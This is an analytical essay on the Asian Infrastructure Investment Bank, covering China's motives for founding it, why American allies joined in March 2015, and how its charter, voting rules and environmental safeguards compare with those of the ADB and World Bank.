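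Development lending is easy to enter because lenders can do it effectively whether they are public or private, large or small. A new bank with $1 billion can pay for a port that is as useful as one the World Bank paid for. But a crisis fund with $1 billion is no help to a country from which investors are withdrawing $30 billion. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy gives several reasons for concentrating crisis lending in one institution. A crisis lender has to monitor financial systems everywhere, have large sums ready at short notice, and impose unpopular conditions, which governments would rather leave to an international body.

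Like Morse and Keohane, Lipscy expects an institution to adapt when its members can credibly threaten to go elsewhere, and he argues that the threat is more credible where entry is easy. His example is Japan, which in the early 1980s began asking for more influence at both the World Bank and the IMF and threatened to withhold money. It succeeded much faster at the World Bank. China's experience looks similar, because Congress approved the World Bank reform about two years after members agreed on it but took five years to approve the IMF's. However, many in Congress objected to the IMF package because of bailouts, so the difference may have had little to do with China's outside options.

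Other attempts to found new lenders give the theory a better test. After a financial crisis broke out in Thailand in July 1997 and spread, Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund that would lend in addition to the IMF. Governments in the region liked the idea, but its backers shelved it when the United States, the European Union and the IMF objected, according to *Beyond the Chiang Mai Initiative*, a study of East Asian financial cooperation. China did not back the proposal. Its officials were negotiating entry to the World Trade Organization and had to consider how the United States would react. According to an East-West Center analysis, they asked Japan to wait until they had decided, but the Japanese official in charge thought there was no time.

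That failure supports Lipscy's argument only weakly. Diplomatic opposition stopped the fund before it could be tested, and the United States also opposed the AIIB but failed to stop it. Development lending may have been the easier field to enter, but China in 2014 also had a much larger economy and larger reserves than Japan had in 1997, and it depended less on Washington.

The Chiang Mai Initiative of 2000 is more telling. Southeast Asian governments, China, Japan and South Korea agreed to lend one another currency in a crisis. Many of them resented the IMF's conduct in 1997 and 1998, yet at first they let a member draw only 10% of its entitlement without an IMF programme. They have since raised the share to 40%. They tied the rest to IMF programmes because none of them wanted to tell a neighbour to cut its budget, and the IMF could already do that.

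The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the BRICS countries. In 2014 the same five governments, with the same complaints about the IMF, founded both a development bank and a crisis fund. For the New Development Bank, each subscribed $10 billion and took 20% of the votes. The bank approves its own loans, and by February 2024 it had sold bonds worth 47.5 billion yuan in China. For the crisis fund, the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, the five promised a total of $100 billion, but a member can draw 70% of its share only if it has an IMF programme. They could lend for development without the World Bank, but they still relied on the IMF in a crisis.

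Newcomers can enter crisis lending if they are rich enough. Since 2008, China's central bank has offered swap lines, which are agreements to lend its currency to other central banks. European governments also built their own bailout funds. But according to Chin and Gallagher, the IMF is still the main lender of last resort for most lower-income countries.

Lipscy's theory supports both sides of the AIIB argument. It strengthens the reply to Morris that a development bank was the feasible alternative for China. But if development banks are easy to start, founding one is weak evidence of anger. Governments founded regional banks for Latin America in 1959, Africa in 1964 and eastern Europe around 1990, though no blocked IMF reform had provoked them. Chin and Gallagher report more than 500 development lenders outside the established multilateral banks, with assets of $20 trillion in 2021. It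 would have been unusual for a great power with the world's largest reserves and a huge construction industry never to start one.

### Weighing the two explanations

Between the Boao speech of 2009 and Xi's announcement in October 2013, the IMF reform missed its target date, Xi came to power, and he launched the Belt and Road. The Belt and Road fits the date of the announcement best. Xi was travelling through Asia that autumn with plans for railways and ports that needed finance, while the IMF reform was late but had not clearly failed. Frustration with the delay may have made him more receptive to the old proposal, but it does not explain why he chose that month. It better explains the larger bank that China proposed in 2014.

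Chinese officials gave reasons that varied partly with their audience. In Washington in October 2015, Jin called the idea "very straightforward" because Asia had savings to spare and needed infrastructure. He also said that Xi was so determined that China would have gone ahead as the only member, but he said this as a joke, after 57 countries had joined, so it doesn't settle the matter. In 2021, speaking in Chinese to a finance forum at home, he said foreign politicians had realised that the bank was "by no means simply for infrastructure". He also gave a general version of the frustration argument, saying that countries create regional institutions, such as the ADB and the Chiang Mai Initiative, when the system as a whole is hard to change. He did not mention Congress.

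China's public campaign for the bank mixed the two as well. According to Snell, China's leaders repeatedly cited the shortage of infrastructure finance and the lack of alternatives to the existing development banks. Wanting an alternative implies some dissatisfaction with those banks, but the reform that Congress was holding up did not cover them.

China would probably have founded an infrastructure bank even if Congress had passed the IMF reform on time. A Chinese think tank had proposed one before the reform package existed, and China went ahead even though it had won a similar reform at the World Bank. The Belt and Road still needed finance that wary neighbours would accept, and 6% of the votes at the IMF was no substitute for an institution of China's own. Lew and Bernanke were right that China was dissatisfied and that the United States had made this worse, but they had much less reason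 to think that one vote in Congress would have prevented the bank.

It is less clear how China would have responded to a much better offer, such as a share of the ADB that matched the size of its economy, a large increase in World Bank capital and a return to infrastructure lending. It might have founded a smaller bank, or founded it later. Nobody made such an offer, and Congress could not have made it alone because Japan and several European governments would have had to agree to parts of it.

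Frustration explains the bank's design better than it explains its founding. The founders based shares largely on the size of each member's economy and reserved about three-quarters of them for Asia, which directly addressed the complaint that votes in the older institutions had not kept up with economic growth. China could instead have set up another state lender, or a regional bank on the ADB's model with rich countries in control. Chatham House argues that China keeps founding multilateral lenders because they give it a say in the rules of development finance, even though bilateral loans do more for its economic interests. The stalled reform also weakened the American case to other governments against the bank, because it was hard to argue that China should work within the existing institutions while Congress was refusing it the votes those governments had already agreed to.

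The records that could settle the matter are in Beijing. Jin told his Washington audience that the finance ministry, the foreign ministry and the central bank had all helped to design the bank. The most useful records would be the papers that reached Xi before he left for Indonesia in October 2013 and whatever the three institutions wrote about earlier drafts. If officials were reacting to Congress, the IMF reform's missed deadline should come up in those papers, perhaps with a discussion of what to do if the reform passed after all. If the bank was an instrument of the Belt and Road, the proposal should appear among the Silk Road plans, with railway routes and cost estimates and little about voting shares. The file on the June 2014 decision to double the capital would be nearly as useful, because frustration with Congress is most likely to have made a difference then.

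## Why American allies joined against Washington's advice

China could found a bank by itself, but it needed other governments to make the bank multilateral, and rich ones for investors to trust its callable capital. It seemed unlikely to attract rich members in October 2014, when 21 Asian states signed the memorandum in Beijing without Japan, South Korea and Australia, the American allies in the region with the most money. Five months later, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Germany, France and Italy had all applied to join.

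### The American objection

Officially, the Obama administration did not oppose the bank. In a Reuters report that NDTV carried on the day of the signing, a State Department spokeswoman said the United States welcomed "the idea of an infrastructure bank for Asia" but urged that it meet international standards of governance and transparency. She called the proposal "ambiguous". In January 2015 Nathan Sheets, a Treasury under secretary, likewise said that new institutions were welcome if they complemented the existing ones and kept to their standards, in remarks quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015).

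One worry was about safeguards, a development bank's rules for preventing environmental and social harm from its projects. A lender with looser rules can approve a dam faster, so borrowers may prefer it, and older banks may then have to relax their own rules or lose business. China's record gave some grounds for concern, since its loans to African governments had carried few conditions on the environment or worker safety. According to Snell, some of the money ended up in the Swiss bank accounts of African leaders.

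American officials also feared that China would have a veto and could use the bank as an instrument of its foreign policy. At the launch, China expected to hold up to half of the capital.

Washington's argument was broader in private than in public. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2024), in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*, cite press reports that US Treasury officials told South Korea and Australia that the bank would challenge American dominance of development finance. Jin Liqun, who was setting up the bank, asked the US ambassador in Beijing to tone down the opposition, without success. An ally that heard both the public and private arguments could reasonably wonder whether any rules would satisfy Washington.

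The US Secretary of State, John Kerry, asked Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, in person to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the Australian Financial Review reported. Abbott's cabinet was already split, according to The China Story's *Australia and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*. The treasurer, Joe Hockey, and the trade minister, Andrew Robb, wanted to join, and China had offered Australia a senior role in running the bank. The foreign minister, Julie Bishop, feared that China could use loans to gain military advantage in vulnerable countries near Australia. Abbott also consulted the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, who urged him to protect the existing banks. Abbott then decided against signing.

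American pressure was probably not the only reason Australia and South Korea delayed joining. According to APJC's *China's cloak of civility hides battle of wills*, Chinese negotiators had given Australia verbal assurances about the board, voting rights and the allocation of money, but the text they sent to Canberra covered none of these in any detail. Even a government that didn't care about American opinion might have waited. South Korea's finance ministry denied that it was giving in to Washington and said it was still negotiating over governance.

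### Three weeks in March

New Zealand joined in January 2015 without much fuss. Luxembourg may have been the first European applicant. Gabusi's *Global standards in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* dates its announcement to 11 March, but Snell dates it to 19 March. Neither country was a major economy, and it was Britain's announcement on 12 March that broke the American campaign.

The chancellor, George Osborne, told Parliament that Britain would apply to become a founding member. An American official complained to the Financial Times that there had been "virtually no consultation", while the G7 group of rich democracies was discussing how to approach the bank. "We are wary about a trend toward constant accommodation of China," the official added. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, ran the report as *US attacks UK over China stance*. The British Treasury replied that Osborne had discussed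 the plan with Lew, his American counterpart. Both accounts may be accurate, because Osborne could have told Lew his plan without asking for an opinion.

Germany, France and Italy followed on 17 March and Switzerland on 20 March. South Korea announced its decision on 26 March and Australia on 29 March, two days before applications closed. Brookings' *Joining the club* counted 26 founding states in mid-March, and a month later there were 57.

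By then the American position had changed. On 31 March, just back from Beijing, Lew said the United States was prepared to welcome the bank as long as it met existing standards, according to Fox Business's *U.S. Scales Back Concern Over Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*. Sheets had said much the same in January, but Lew was no longer asking anyone to stay out.

### What the allies said they wanted

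All of these governments said they were joining to shape the rules. Osborne told Parliament that Britain would take part in the negotiations "with a view to ensuring" that the bank followed best practice on governance and safeguards. The German finance ministry used similar words on behalf of Germany, France and Italy (Fox Business, *Germany, France, Italy follow Britain with plans to join Chinese-led Asian bank*). The Australian government set more specific conditions, saying that the board of directors must have authority over key investment decisions and that no one country could control the bank (Abbott, 2015, *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*).

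The argument that joining would give allies influence over the bank's rules was convenient, because it let a government present defying Washington as helping Washington's own cause. It was also sincere to some extent, since the Europeans did press for existing standards in the charter. But influence over the rules depends on being able to refuse to join. Osborne (2015) formally kept that option by putting off a final decision until governments had negotiated the charter. Thomas Wright, in Brookings' *A special argument*, doubted that anyone would believe a British government so focused on commerce would really refuse.

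The second reason was commercial, and governments were fairly open about it. Osborne wanted to give British companies "the best opportunity to work and invest in the world's fastest growing markets", according to the UK government's *UK announces plans to join Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015). South Korea's finance ministry expected the bank to bring work for the country's construction, communications and transport companies, The Korea Herald reported. China was by then South Korea's largest trading partner. Australian ministers made the same case in June, when they made the final decision to join at a cost of about A$930 million over five years (Australian Treasury's *Australia to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015)).

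The bank's contracts turned out to be a poor reason to join, however. The charter lets companies from any country bid, so an American builder can bid for the same contracts as a British one. Governments could not have been sure of this in March 2015, because the ADB limits bidding to companies from its member states. They may also have cared less about contracts than about goodwill in Beijing.

Goodwill mattered most to Britain because of the City of London, its financial centre. Osborne wanted London to become the main place outside Asia for business in China's currency, the renminbi. In October 2014 his government became the first in the West to issue a renminbi bond. Britain also received more Chinese investment than any other European country, according to Brookings' *Dividing the West*, and Chinese investors owned nearly 10% of Thames Water, the country's largest water company.

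Luxembourg, Frankfurt and Paris were also competing for renminbi trading, according to Gabusi, and South Korea wanted a share of it too. The bank later sold its first bonds in London, but Gabusi attributes this largely to London's general strengths as a financial centre. It is hard to show that membership brought any of these governments business it would not have got anyway, but each feared being the only one outside.

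### How one applicant can change the rest

A made-up example shows how this fear can work. Suppose that five allies, A to E, are each deciding whether to join. Membership is worth 30 points to each of them for its own sake. It is worth another 10 points for every other ally inside, because the bank becomes more respectable, the members can press for better rules together, and Washington finds it harder to single anyone out. A state that joins before the founders' deadline gets 10 points more for its say over the charter. If n is the number of other allies already inside, then:

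gain = 30 + 10n + 10

But defying the United States also harms each ally. The harm is smallest for A and largest for E, which depends most on American protection.

| Ally | Cost of defying Washington | Allies already inside | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 2 | 60 |
| D | 65 | 3 | 70 |
| E | 75 | 4 | 80 |

Country A joins because it would gain 40 and lose 35. B would have refused on the first day, when it stood to gain 40 and lose 45, but with A inside it gains 50, so it joins too. That leads C to join, then D, then E, without any country changing its mind about China or the United States.

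If A's cost rises from 35 to 45 and nothing else changes, A stays out, so B stays out, and so do the rest. A small difference in one government's calculation decides whether five allies join or none. Removing the deadline has the same effect even if A's cost stays at 35, because A's gain falls to 30 and it would rather wait.

The example also shows a weakness in the American strategy, which depended on each government trusting the others to stay out. The official who complained about Britain argued that large economies could have more influence by "staying on the outside and trying to shape the standards". That may well have been true if they all stayed out, but the reward for joining was growing as the deadline approached. Wright made the related criticism that Britain had weakened the bargaining position of Australia and South Korea by joining while they were in delicate talks with Beijing.

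The order of joining fits the example fairly well. Britain and the other Europeans, which had little at stake in Asian security, went first, and South Korea and Australia, which had more to fear from American displeasure, went last. Days before South Korea applied, The Korea Herald reported that officials said the decision would come after Britain, Germany, France and Italy had announced their positions. Bishop, who had led the opposition in Canberra, said on 25 March that "with a number of nations joining up" the bank was an opportunity for Australia (Bishop 2015, transcript, *Australia China Business Council Networking Day*).

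The deadline for becoming a founding member also mattered. Choi Hee-nam, a South Korean deputy finance minister, told The Korea Herald that joining in time let the country state its views on the charter and collect "the premium offered to all founding members". The charter gives each founder only 600 extra votes out of more than a million, so the main advantage was taking part in the negotiations while the charter could still be changed.

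But a rush before a deadline doesn't prove that one applicant influenced the others. Governments that had decided independently would also have waited until the last fortnight to apply. France was about to make its own announcement when Britain made its announcement, according to *Dividing the West*, and three large countries rarely settle a foreign policy question in five days. Australia had been negotiating for months. Britain's announcement probably made the final decision easier in Seoul and Canberra, where governments were divided or nervous, and affected only the timing in Paris and Berlin.

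### What China did to bring them in

In *Contesting Contested Multilateralism*, the political scientists Knoerich and Urdinez give China a larger role in the allies' decisions than this section has so far. To explain why Western countries joined, they interviewed officials and others close to the decisions, analysed government statements and ran regressions. They concluded that China had created the demand for membership. They call the result "induced agency", meaning that Western governments had real choices and influence because China had given them both.

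By their account, China needed creditor countries. Without them the bank would have been a small organisation of Asian borrowers, so China set it up to suit Western economic and political aims. China then courted Western governments one by one and encouraged them to talk to each other about joining, which helped persuade more of them to join. Finally, it let them help design the bank, which moved the bank from challenging the existing system towards fitting into it.

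This explains why membership was worth so much, which the tipping example leaves unexplained. It also makes the allies' success in shaping the rules look less like a victory over China, because China had reason to want the same result. Gabusi similarly suggests that China was probably ready to accept European standards in exchange for European members. A bank with those members would be a diplomatic success and a safer borrower.

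The division of shares also favored some allies over others. The founders had reserved three-quarters of the shares for the region, so Australia received about 3.7% of the capital and Britain about 3.1%, although the British economy was roughly twice as large. The rule helped make Australia and South Korea, the two allies the United States had lobbied hardest, two of the larger shareholders.

American policy at the older banks also helped China attract members. Scott Morris, who also traces part of China's own frustration to the limits on those banks' capital, thinks the same limits drew in other countries. He argues in *Responding to AIIB* that China could offer more infrastructure finance, and the commercial opportunities that came with it, when the established banks had little prospect of more money, largely because of American resistance.

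### The states that stayed out and the ones that could not get in

Whatever the United States thought of the bank's standards, it had a simple reason not to join, which was that Congress would have had to approve the money. Robert Kahn pointed out in the Albert and Kahn interview that Congress had not even passed the less controversial IMF reform. Legislators might also have attached conditions, such as penalties for countries that manipulate their currencies, and the administration needed its influence in Congress for a Pacific trade agreement. Joining and then failing to pay would have been worse than staying out. The Macau Daily Times reported that officials in Beijing with Lew said only that the United States preferred to work through existing institutions.

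The American advice to allies looks rather self-interested. The administration could not join, so any ally that did would have influence the United States lacked.

Japan said that joining would be premature until the bank had proved that it met international standards. It also had more to lose than any other government from a successful rival to the Japanese-led ADB. Takehiko Nakao, then the ADB's president, said in October 2014, "I understand it, but I don't welcome it." He was more welcoming in public by the following spring, but Japan still did not apply. Qian and colleagues, citing other research, attribute Japan's decision to stay out to its relationship with the United States. These explanations are compatible. Japan might have stayed out even without American persuasion, so it is a poor test of whether that persuasion worked.

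Canada, the remaining G7 country, applied in August 2016 and joined, though it later suspended its ties with the bank.

Taiwan announced on March 31, 2015 that it would apply to join the new bank. It seemed to qualify, since the bank was open to members of the ADB and Taiwan belongs to the ADB as "Taipei, China". China rejected its application to be a founder. According to the Congressional Research Service, China said Taiwan could apply later as an ordinary member, but only under an "appropriate name" and only if it asked the Chinese finance ministry to apply on its behalf. Taiwanese officials gave up in April 2016, saying they would apply only "with equality and dignity". This was the membership question that mattered most to China, and China decided it without leaving it to the other founders. The bank did not yet exist when China rejected the founding application, so no board or vote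 was involved.

North Korea was ineligible for a different reason. Applicants had to belong to the World Bank or the ADB, and it belonged to neither. South Korean officials said the bank's shareholders could still vote to finance projects there. Critics described the bank as an alternative to the Western-led system, but countries outside that system's institutions could not join.

### Whether American opposition backfired

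Evan Feigenbaum, a State Department official under George W. Bush, wrote that the attempt to halt or marginalise the bank "failed miserably". That is hard to dispute as a description of the effort to keep allies out, although the effort did work for about five months. A stronger claim is that the United States would have been better off saying nothing. It lobbied in public and then rebuked Britain, which turned a modest decision about a development bank into a test of loyalty that Washington lost.

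Lew, however, told a House committee in March 2016 that the administration had made the case for high standards to China and the other participants. "And I think we've had a lot of success," he said, pointing to the operating rules the bank had adopted.

The dates partly support Lew's view. Several of the changes came before the large European countries joined the negotiations. Many had expected China to have the final say over the bank's decisions, but in late March 2015 the South Korean finance ministry said that this power had moved to the board of directors. Abbott's government reported good progress on design, governance and transparency "over the past few months". Hockey told a business audience that Australia had helped improve the framework China was now proposing (Australian Treasury's *Australia China Business Council* (2015)). Australia and South Korea won these changes by holding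 off on joining, which they did partly because of American pressure.

However, both governments were about to reverse their position, so they had an interest in saying they had won something. They might have made the same demands without American encouragement. One of the main improvements, the fall in China's expected stake from as much as half to about 30%, was possible because so many other countries had taken shares. If the American campaign had succeeded, China would have had a larger share of a bank with fewer members able to object.

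The pressure achieved little on the veto. The Wall Street Journal reported that China had won over the Europeans by indicating that it would not seek veto power, but the Chinese foreign ministry denied this. The charter required 75% of the votes for the most important decisions, so China could block them with its 26%. The allies joined even though the American warning about the veto was correct.

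The evidence therefore supports Lew's case for pressing China on standards much better than it supports asking allies to stay out of the bank. The administration could have pressed China without asking allies to stay out. Robert Zoellick, a former World Bank president, thought it should have engaged China together with other countries or offered an alternative. Unlike the warning, either approach might have given the allies a reason to act together.

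Washington also had little to threaten its allies with. Qian and colleagues looked for signs of punishment in the American director's votes at the World Bank. They compared US positions on projects in countries that helped found the AIIB with US positions on projects elsewhere, controlling for fixed differences between countries and between years, and used United Nations votes to measure how close each country was to the United States. The United States became more likely to oppose or abstain on projects in founding countries that usually sided with it, but not in more distant founders or in friendly countries that joined after it had dropped its opposition to the AIIB.

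Congress requires the American director to vote against some kinds of project, which complicates the comparison, though the researchers argue that most of these mandates leave room for discretion. The effect on American votes was strongest for projects other than infrastructure, where the new bank could not replace the World Bank's money. But the World Bank approves nearly every project however the United States votes, so the founders still got their loans. Britain, Germany and Australia do not borrow from the World Bank at all, so Washington could not punish them even in this way.

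## The case that the bank adopted existing lending standards

The United States had warned that the AIIB might lend on looser terms than the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (ADB). Scholars who have since studied the bank's rules tend to find them rather ordinary. *The AIIB as an ordinary development bank* (2026) concludes that the design follows best practice for multilateral development banks, a surprising result if one expects an authoritarian government to build authoritarian institutions. According to American University's *Tamar Gutner, The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, the political scientist Tamar Gutner argues in a 2025 book that the bank is largely "cut from the same cloth" as its peers, but also warns that it could become a showcase.

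### The charter and its models

The ADB is the natural comparison because it works in the same region and its founders modelled it closely on the World Bank. Ransdell (2018), in *Institutional Innovation by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, compared the two Asian banks' charters, by-laws and policies and found largely similar structures. The AIIB's negotiators took most of their operating principles from the ADB and copied some of its clauses on staff privileges word for word. Both banks promise to finance mainly specific projects, to finance nothing in a member's territory if that member objects, and to avoid lending too much to any one country.

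| | AIIB | ADB | World Bank (main lending arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capital that members pay in | 20% | 5% | about 7% |
| Largest voting share | China, 26.4% | Japan and the United States, 12.7% each | United States, about 16% |
| Board | 12 directors, non-resident and unpaid | 12 directors, resident | 25 directors, resident |
| Nationality of every president so far | Chinese | Japanese | American |
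| Who can bid for contracts | Companies from any country | Normally companies from member countries | Companies from any country |
| Political considerations in lending | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The AIIB's stated purpose is narrower than those of the older banks. Its charter commits it to sustainable development, wealth creation and better infrastructure connections in Asia, and to working closely with other development institutions. The preamble presents the bank as a complement to the existing lenders.

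The AIIB's capital rules are more cautious than the ADB's, at least for now. At the end of 2025, ADB members had subscribed $145.8 billion, of which only $7.3 billion was paid-in capital. But the ADB started in 1966 with half of its capital paid in, and the proportion fell as members added callable capital. The AIIB's proportion could fall in the same way.

All three charters have almost the same rule against political lending, which says that staff may not consider a member's political character and must base their decisions only on economic considerations. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which Western governments founded to help former communist countries, has no such rule, and its charter favours multiparty democracy. China has long objected to political conditions on loans, so it gave up nothing by copying the World Bank's rule. The negotiators also agreed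 that the AIIB would take no position on territorial disputes, which matters because its members include both India and Pakistan.

### How the votes work

Each member of the AIIB has up to three kinds of votes. Members share "basic votes" equally, and these make up 12% of the total. They also get one vote for each share, and each founder gets another 600. If V is the total number of votes and N the number of members, then:

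votes = (0.12 × V) / N + shares + 600 (founders only)

In mid-2026 the bank had 106 full members and about 1,136,850 votes, including 1,287 basic votes for each member. AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited) for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) list 50 shares each for Brazil, a founder, and Algeria, which joined in December 2019.

| Member | Basic votes | Share votes | Founder votes | Total |
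|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1,287 | 50 | 0 | 1,337 |
| Brazil | 1,287 | 50 | 600 | 1,937 |
| China | 1,287 | 297,804 | 600 | 299,691 |

The founder bonus gives Brazil 45% more votes than Algeria for the same money, but it adds only 0.2% to China's total. Ransdell points out that founder votes are far too few to act as the check on China that some commentators expected. The comparison between Brazil and Algeria may not last, because Brazil has asked for more shares. AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* for December 2025 record a proposal to give Brazil longer to pay for them.

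Shareholding accounts for about 85% of the voting power at the AIIB. Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel and a former assistant general counsel at the World Bank, notes that this is a smaller proportion than at many other development banks. As a result, China's 30.5% of the shares gives it only 26.4% of the votes, a figure from the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

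That is still enough for a veto. The most important decisions need a "super majority", meaning two-thirds of the governors with at least three-quarters of all votes. The other 105 members have 73.6% between them, so they cannot reach three-quarters without China even if they all agree. China can therefore block:

- an increase in the bank's capital or in its lending limit
- the election or removal of a president
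- a change in the size of the board, or a move to make it resident
- most amendments to the charter.

The board of directors also needs three-quarters of the votes to decide major policies or delegate powers to the president. An ordinary loan needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, so China cannot block one alone. To get one approved against united opposition, China would need allies with almost another 24% of the votes. Some negotiators expected China to find those allies easily, because Asian and other regional members have about three-quarters of the votes.

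Ransdell suggested in 2018 that Japan might end China's narrow veto by joining late. That would no longer work unless the bank created new shares, which China could veto. Even if other members bought every share the bank can still issue and paid all their arrears, China would have about 25.5% of the votes, just above the 25% threshold for a veto. Negotiators said, though, that China would have given up the veto if Japan and the United States had joined as founders.

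No single country can block a three-quarters majority at the ADB. Japan and the United States together hold 25.4% of the votes, so they can block one only if they agree. The AIIB's rules are more flexible in one respect. A super majority can change some things, such as the make-up of the board, that the ADB could change only by amending its charter.

China adopted the older banks' privileges for large shareholders along with their standards. It also kept members' pre-emptive right to buy new shares, which only a unanimous vote can remove. India, with about 7.5% of the votes, could one day have the same difficulty gaining a larger share that China had at the World Bank.

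### Environmental and social rules

The AIIB's charter requires every project to comply with the bank's environmental and social policies, which the ADB's charter does not explicitly require of its projects. The negotiators agreed in their report of shared understandings, one of the bank's basic documents, that such policies "should be based on international best practices" (AIIB 2015). The directors adopted an Environmental and Social Framework in February 2016, a month after the bank opened and four months before it announced its first projects.

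The framework works much as the older banks' safeguards do. Staff categorise each project by its likely harm. A dam that would displace villages goes in the highest category and needs a full impact assessment, while a training programme needs almost nothing. Separate standards cover assessing and managing harm, resettling people against their will and protecting Indigenous peoples, and the bank has a list of activities it will not finance. The borrower prepares the assessment and a plan to limit the damage. The bank reviews both before it commits money, and monitors the work afterwards.

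The AIIB differs from the ADB mainly in how readily it accepts a borrower's own rules. Middle-income countries have complained since at least the early 2000s that they have to satisfy both their own environmental procedures and the lender's. The World Bank and the ADB tried to address this with pilot schemes, but required national rules to be so close to their own that few countries could use the schemes. The AIIB lets a borrower use its own system for part or all of a project if it can show that the results will be materially consistent with the bank's framework. The ADB wants to strengthen national systems before it relies on them, whereas the AIIB argues that using them is the best way to strengthen them. The AIIB's approach could save time without reducing protection, depending on what its staff accept as "materially consistent", and critics wanted binding criteria.

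The framework also refers to human rights and labour rights. But when Ransdell looked at projects in Oman that the bank had assessed under its own standards, he found no mention of either in the evaluation.

The bank amended the framework in 2019 and revised it more thoroughly in 2021, when it set minimum periods for publishing environmental documents before a project's approval. AIIB managers reported that in one group of project documents for the last quarter of 2025, 35 of 45 met their publication deadlines. The other ten were between one and 45 working days late, mostly because staff submitted them late or the review took longer than planned.

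The bank set up its complaints system later than its safeguards. The directors approved the Project-affected People's Mechanism in December 2018, more than two years after the bank's first loans. People who believe a project has harmed or will harm them can ask for mediation or for a review of whether the bank followed its own rules. The World Bank has had an inspection panel for such cases since 1993. Critics say the AIIB's version is too hard to use.

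### What the bank does differently

The AIIB differs most from the World Bank and ADB in how its directors oversee lending. World Bank and ADB directors work full-time at headquarters, are paid by their bank and approve loans week by week. The AIIB's directors live elsewhere, receive no pay from the bank and met about four times a year in its early years.

People disagree about whether the lack of a resident board weakens the bank. Resident boards are expensive and can slow decisions. Ransdell cites an estimate that the Inter-American Development Bank's board costs about $70 million a year. The European Investment Bank manages without one. But Japan considered a resident board essential, and one scholar called it a minimum condition for a bank's autonomy. Ransdell worries that directors paid by their governments will act as those governments' agents. That concern seems fair, although directors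 at the older banks also vote largely as their governments tell them to, whether or not the bank pays them.

The bank had about 750 staff from 82 economies in January 2026 (AIIB, 2026), compared with around 4,000 at the ADB. A smaller staff keeps loans cheaper, since borrowers pay for the bank's overheads. But borrowers also go to development banks for technical advice, and a bank with fewer staff can offer less of it. It may also miss problems on building sites.

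The third departure is that the president can approve some projects without a board vote. The charter allowed the directors to delegate this power, and an early draft policy would have let the president approve public-sector loans of up to $300 million. The directors kept all approvals to themselves at first but have since delegated some, which the fact sheet lists as a mark of a "21st-century" development bank. World Bank directors rarely reject a project, so losing the vote may matter less than it seems, but the AIIB's directors do lose a chance to ask questions before the money is committed.

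The AIIB has also shown less interest in cheap loans for the poorest countries, which both older banks provide on a large scale. By May 2018 it had one special fund, with $50 million from China, which paid for preparing projects rather than building them.

### How it works with the older banks

In its early years the bank mostly lent alongside others. Three of its first four projects, in June 2016, involved the World Bank, the ADB or the EBRD. When lenders co-finance a project, one usually takes the lead, and the borrower follows only the lead lender's environmental and purchasing rules. Ransdell found that by August 2017 the AIIB had used other development banks' standards for all its co-financed projects and most of those it financed alone. The bank had its own framework by then but had hardly used it.

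It now relies on partners less, though still heavily. Of more than 360 projects it had approved by January 2026, over 130 were with other development banks:

| Partner | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ADB | 67 | $16.3 billion |
| World Bank | 56 | $13.6 billion |
| EBRD | 15 | $1.8 billion |

That is a little over a third of the projects. If the $31.7 billion is all the AIIB's own money, it is about 45% of the amount approved. The AIIB plans more co-financing in 2026. For the remaining projects, the bank's own rules and staff matter much more than they did in 2017, so the early record is a poor guide to how well the bank enforces standards on its own.

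In 2023 the AIIB also agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion of the World Bank's loans to governments. If a borrower stops paying on a guaranteed loan, the AIIB covers the loss. Because the AIIB bears this risk, the World Bank can set aside less capital for those loans and lend more to other borrowers. In giving the guarantee, the AIIB relies on the World Bank's judgement about projects it did not prepare itself.

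In March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB put all activities relating to Russia and Belarus on hold and under review. The World Bank had stopped its own programmes there a day earlier. This was the clearest test of whether the AIIB would act like its peers under political pressure, because Russia is its third-largest shareholder and a close partner of China. Management said it was acting in the bank's best interests, a financial reason that avoided conflict with the charter's bar on political decisions. Both countries were still members in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the bank has formally lifted the hold.

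One reason for the hold is that the bank would find it hard to manage without American investors. Its accounts show that it owed $43.4 billion in June 2026, 58% of it in US dollars, and its main borrowing programme consists of bonds registered with the American securities regulator.

### Whether the standards were there from the start

The bank had no published safeguards when Xi Jinping announced it in 2013. The charter that governments signed in June 2015 guaranteed open bidding and required environmental and social policies. The negotiators' reference to best practice also went further than earlier Chinese statements. The main commitments therefore came between the announcement and the opening, and the complaints mechanism and fuller disclosure rules followed after the bank had started lending.

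This timing fits the main claim of *The AIIB as an ordinary development bank*, that China made concessions to win members. The paper finds that China made them in the negotiations to bring in European countries and improve the bank's reputation, because it wanted status abroad that would help demonstrate the government's legitimacy at home.

The dates do not prove that the Europeans were responsible. Asian governments had been negotiating since November 2014, and Australia and South Korea had won changes before they applied. Anyone drafting a development bank's charter would have started from an existing charter. Gutner gives much of the credit to a group of government and development-bank experts who designed the AIIB to reflect existing norms.

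### Which cause did most

Those experts shaped the text. The bank employed former World Bank staff to help develop its safeguards, and Lichtenstein came from the World Bank's legal department. China had financed much construction in Africa and at home but had little experience of detailed environmental rules for foreign loans, so it needed people who had written such rules before. Their influence explains why the documents resemble those of existing lenders, but not why China hired them when it could have chosen people with other ideas.

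The need for a top credit rating gave China a more basic reason to follow the older banks. The AIIB has $43.4 billion of debt, more than twice its $19.5 billion in paid-in capital. If investors demanded another half a percentage point of interest on that debt, it would cost the bank about $217 million a year, roughly a third of its net interest income at the rate of early 2026. The terms of most of its loans allow the bank to pass this cost on to borrowers, but then fewer governments would want the loans. China's own credit rating is below AAA, so the bank could not rely on its largest shareholder's credit alone. It needed rich members, plenty of paid-in capital and careful financial management. All three major agencies gave it their top rating in 2017.

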